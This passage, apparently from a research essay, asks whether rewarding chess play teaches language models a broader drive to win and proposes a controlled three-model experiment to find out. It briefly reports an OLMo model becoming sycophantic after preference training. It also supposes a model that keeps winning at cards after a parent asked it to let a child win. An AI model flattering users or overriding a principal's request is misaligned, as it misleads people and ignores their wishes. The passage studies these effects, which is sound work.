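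A general preference for winning would have to show up in tasks that no chess engine had graded. For example, the model might keep playing to win at cards after a parent asked it to let a child win, or choose winning an argument over reaching an agreement in a forced-choice test. Even within chess, strong play need not be a fixed aim, since in UniMaia a description of two weak players was enough to change a strong network's output.

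Training on chess could still have wider effects, in the way that training on neutral preference pairs made an OLMo model more sycophantic. The chess skill generalized very little, as the poor results on unusual checkmates showed, but a competitive manner might generalize more easily. None of these studies measured the models' preferences before and after the chess training.

An experimenter could test whether rewarding good chess moves teaches a model to favour winning more broadly by comparing three copies of the same model. One would get no further training, one would be rewarded for the best moves, and one would be rewarded for the worst moves for just as long. All three would then make the same forced choices about winning and losing outside chess. If only the copy trained on the best moves came to favour winning, the reward would have taught it something broader than chess. If both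 trained copies changed in the same way, the cause would more likely be the extra training or the repeated exposure to games.
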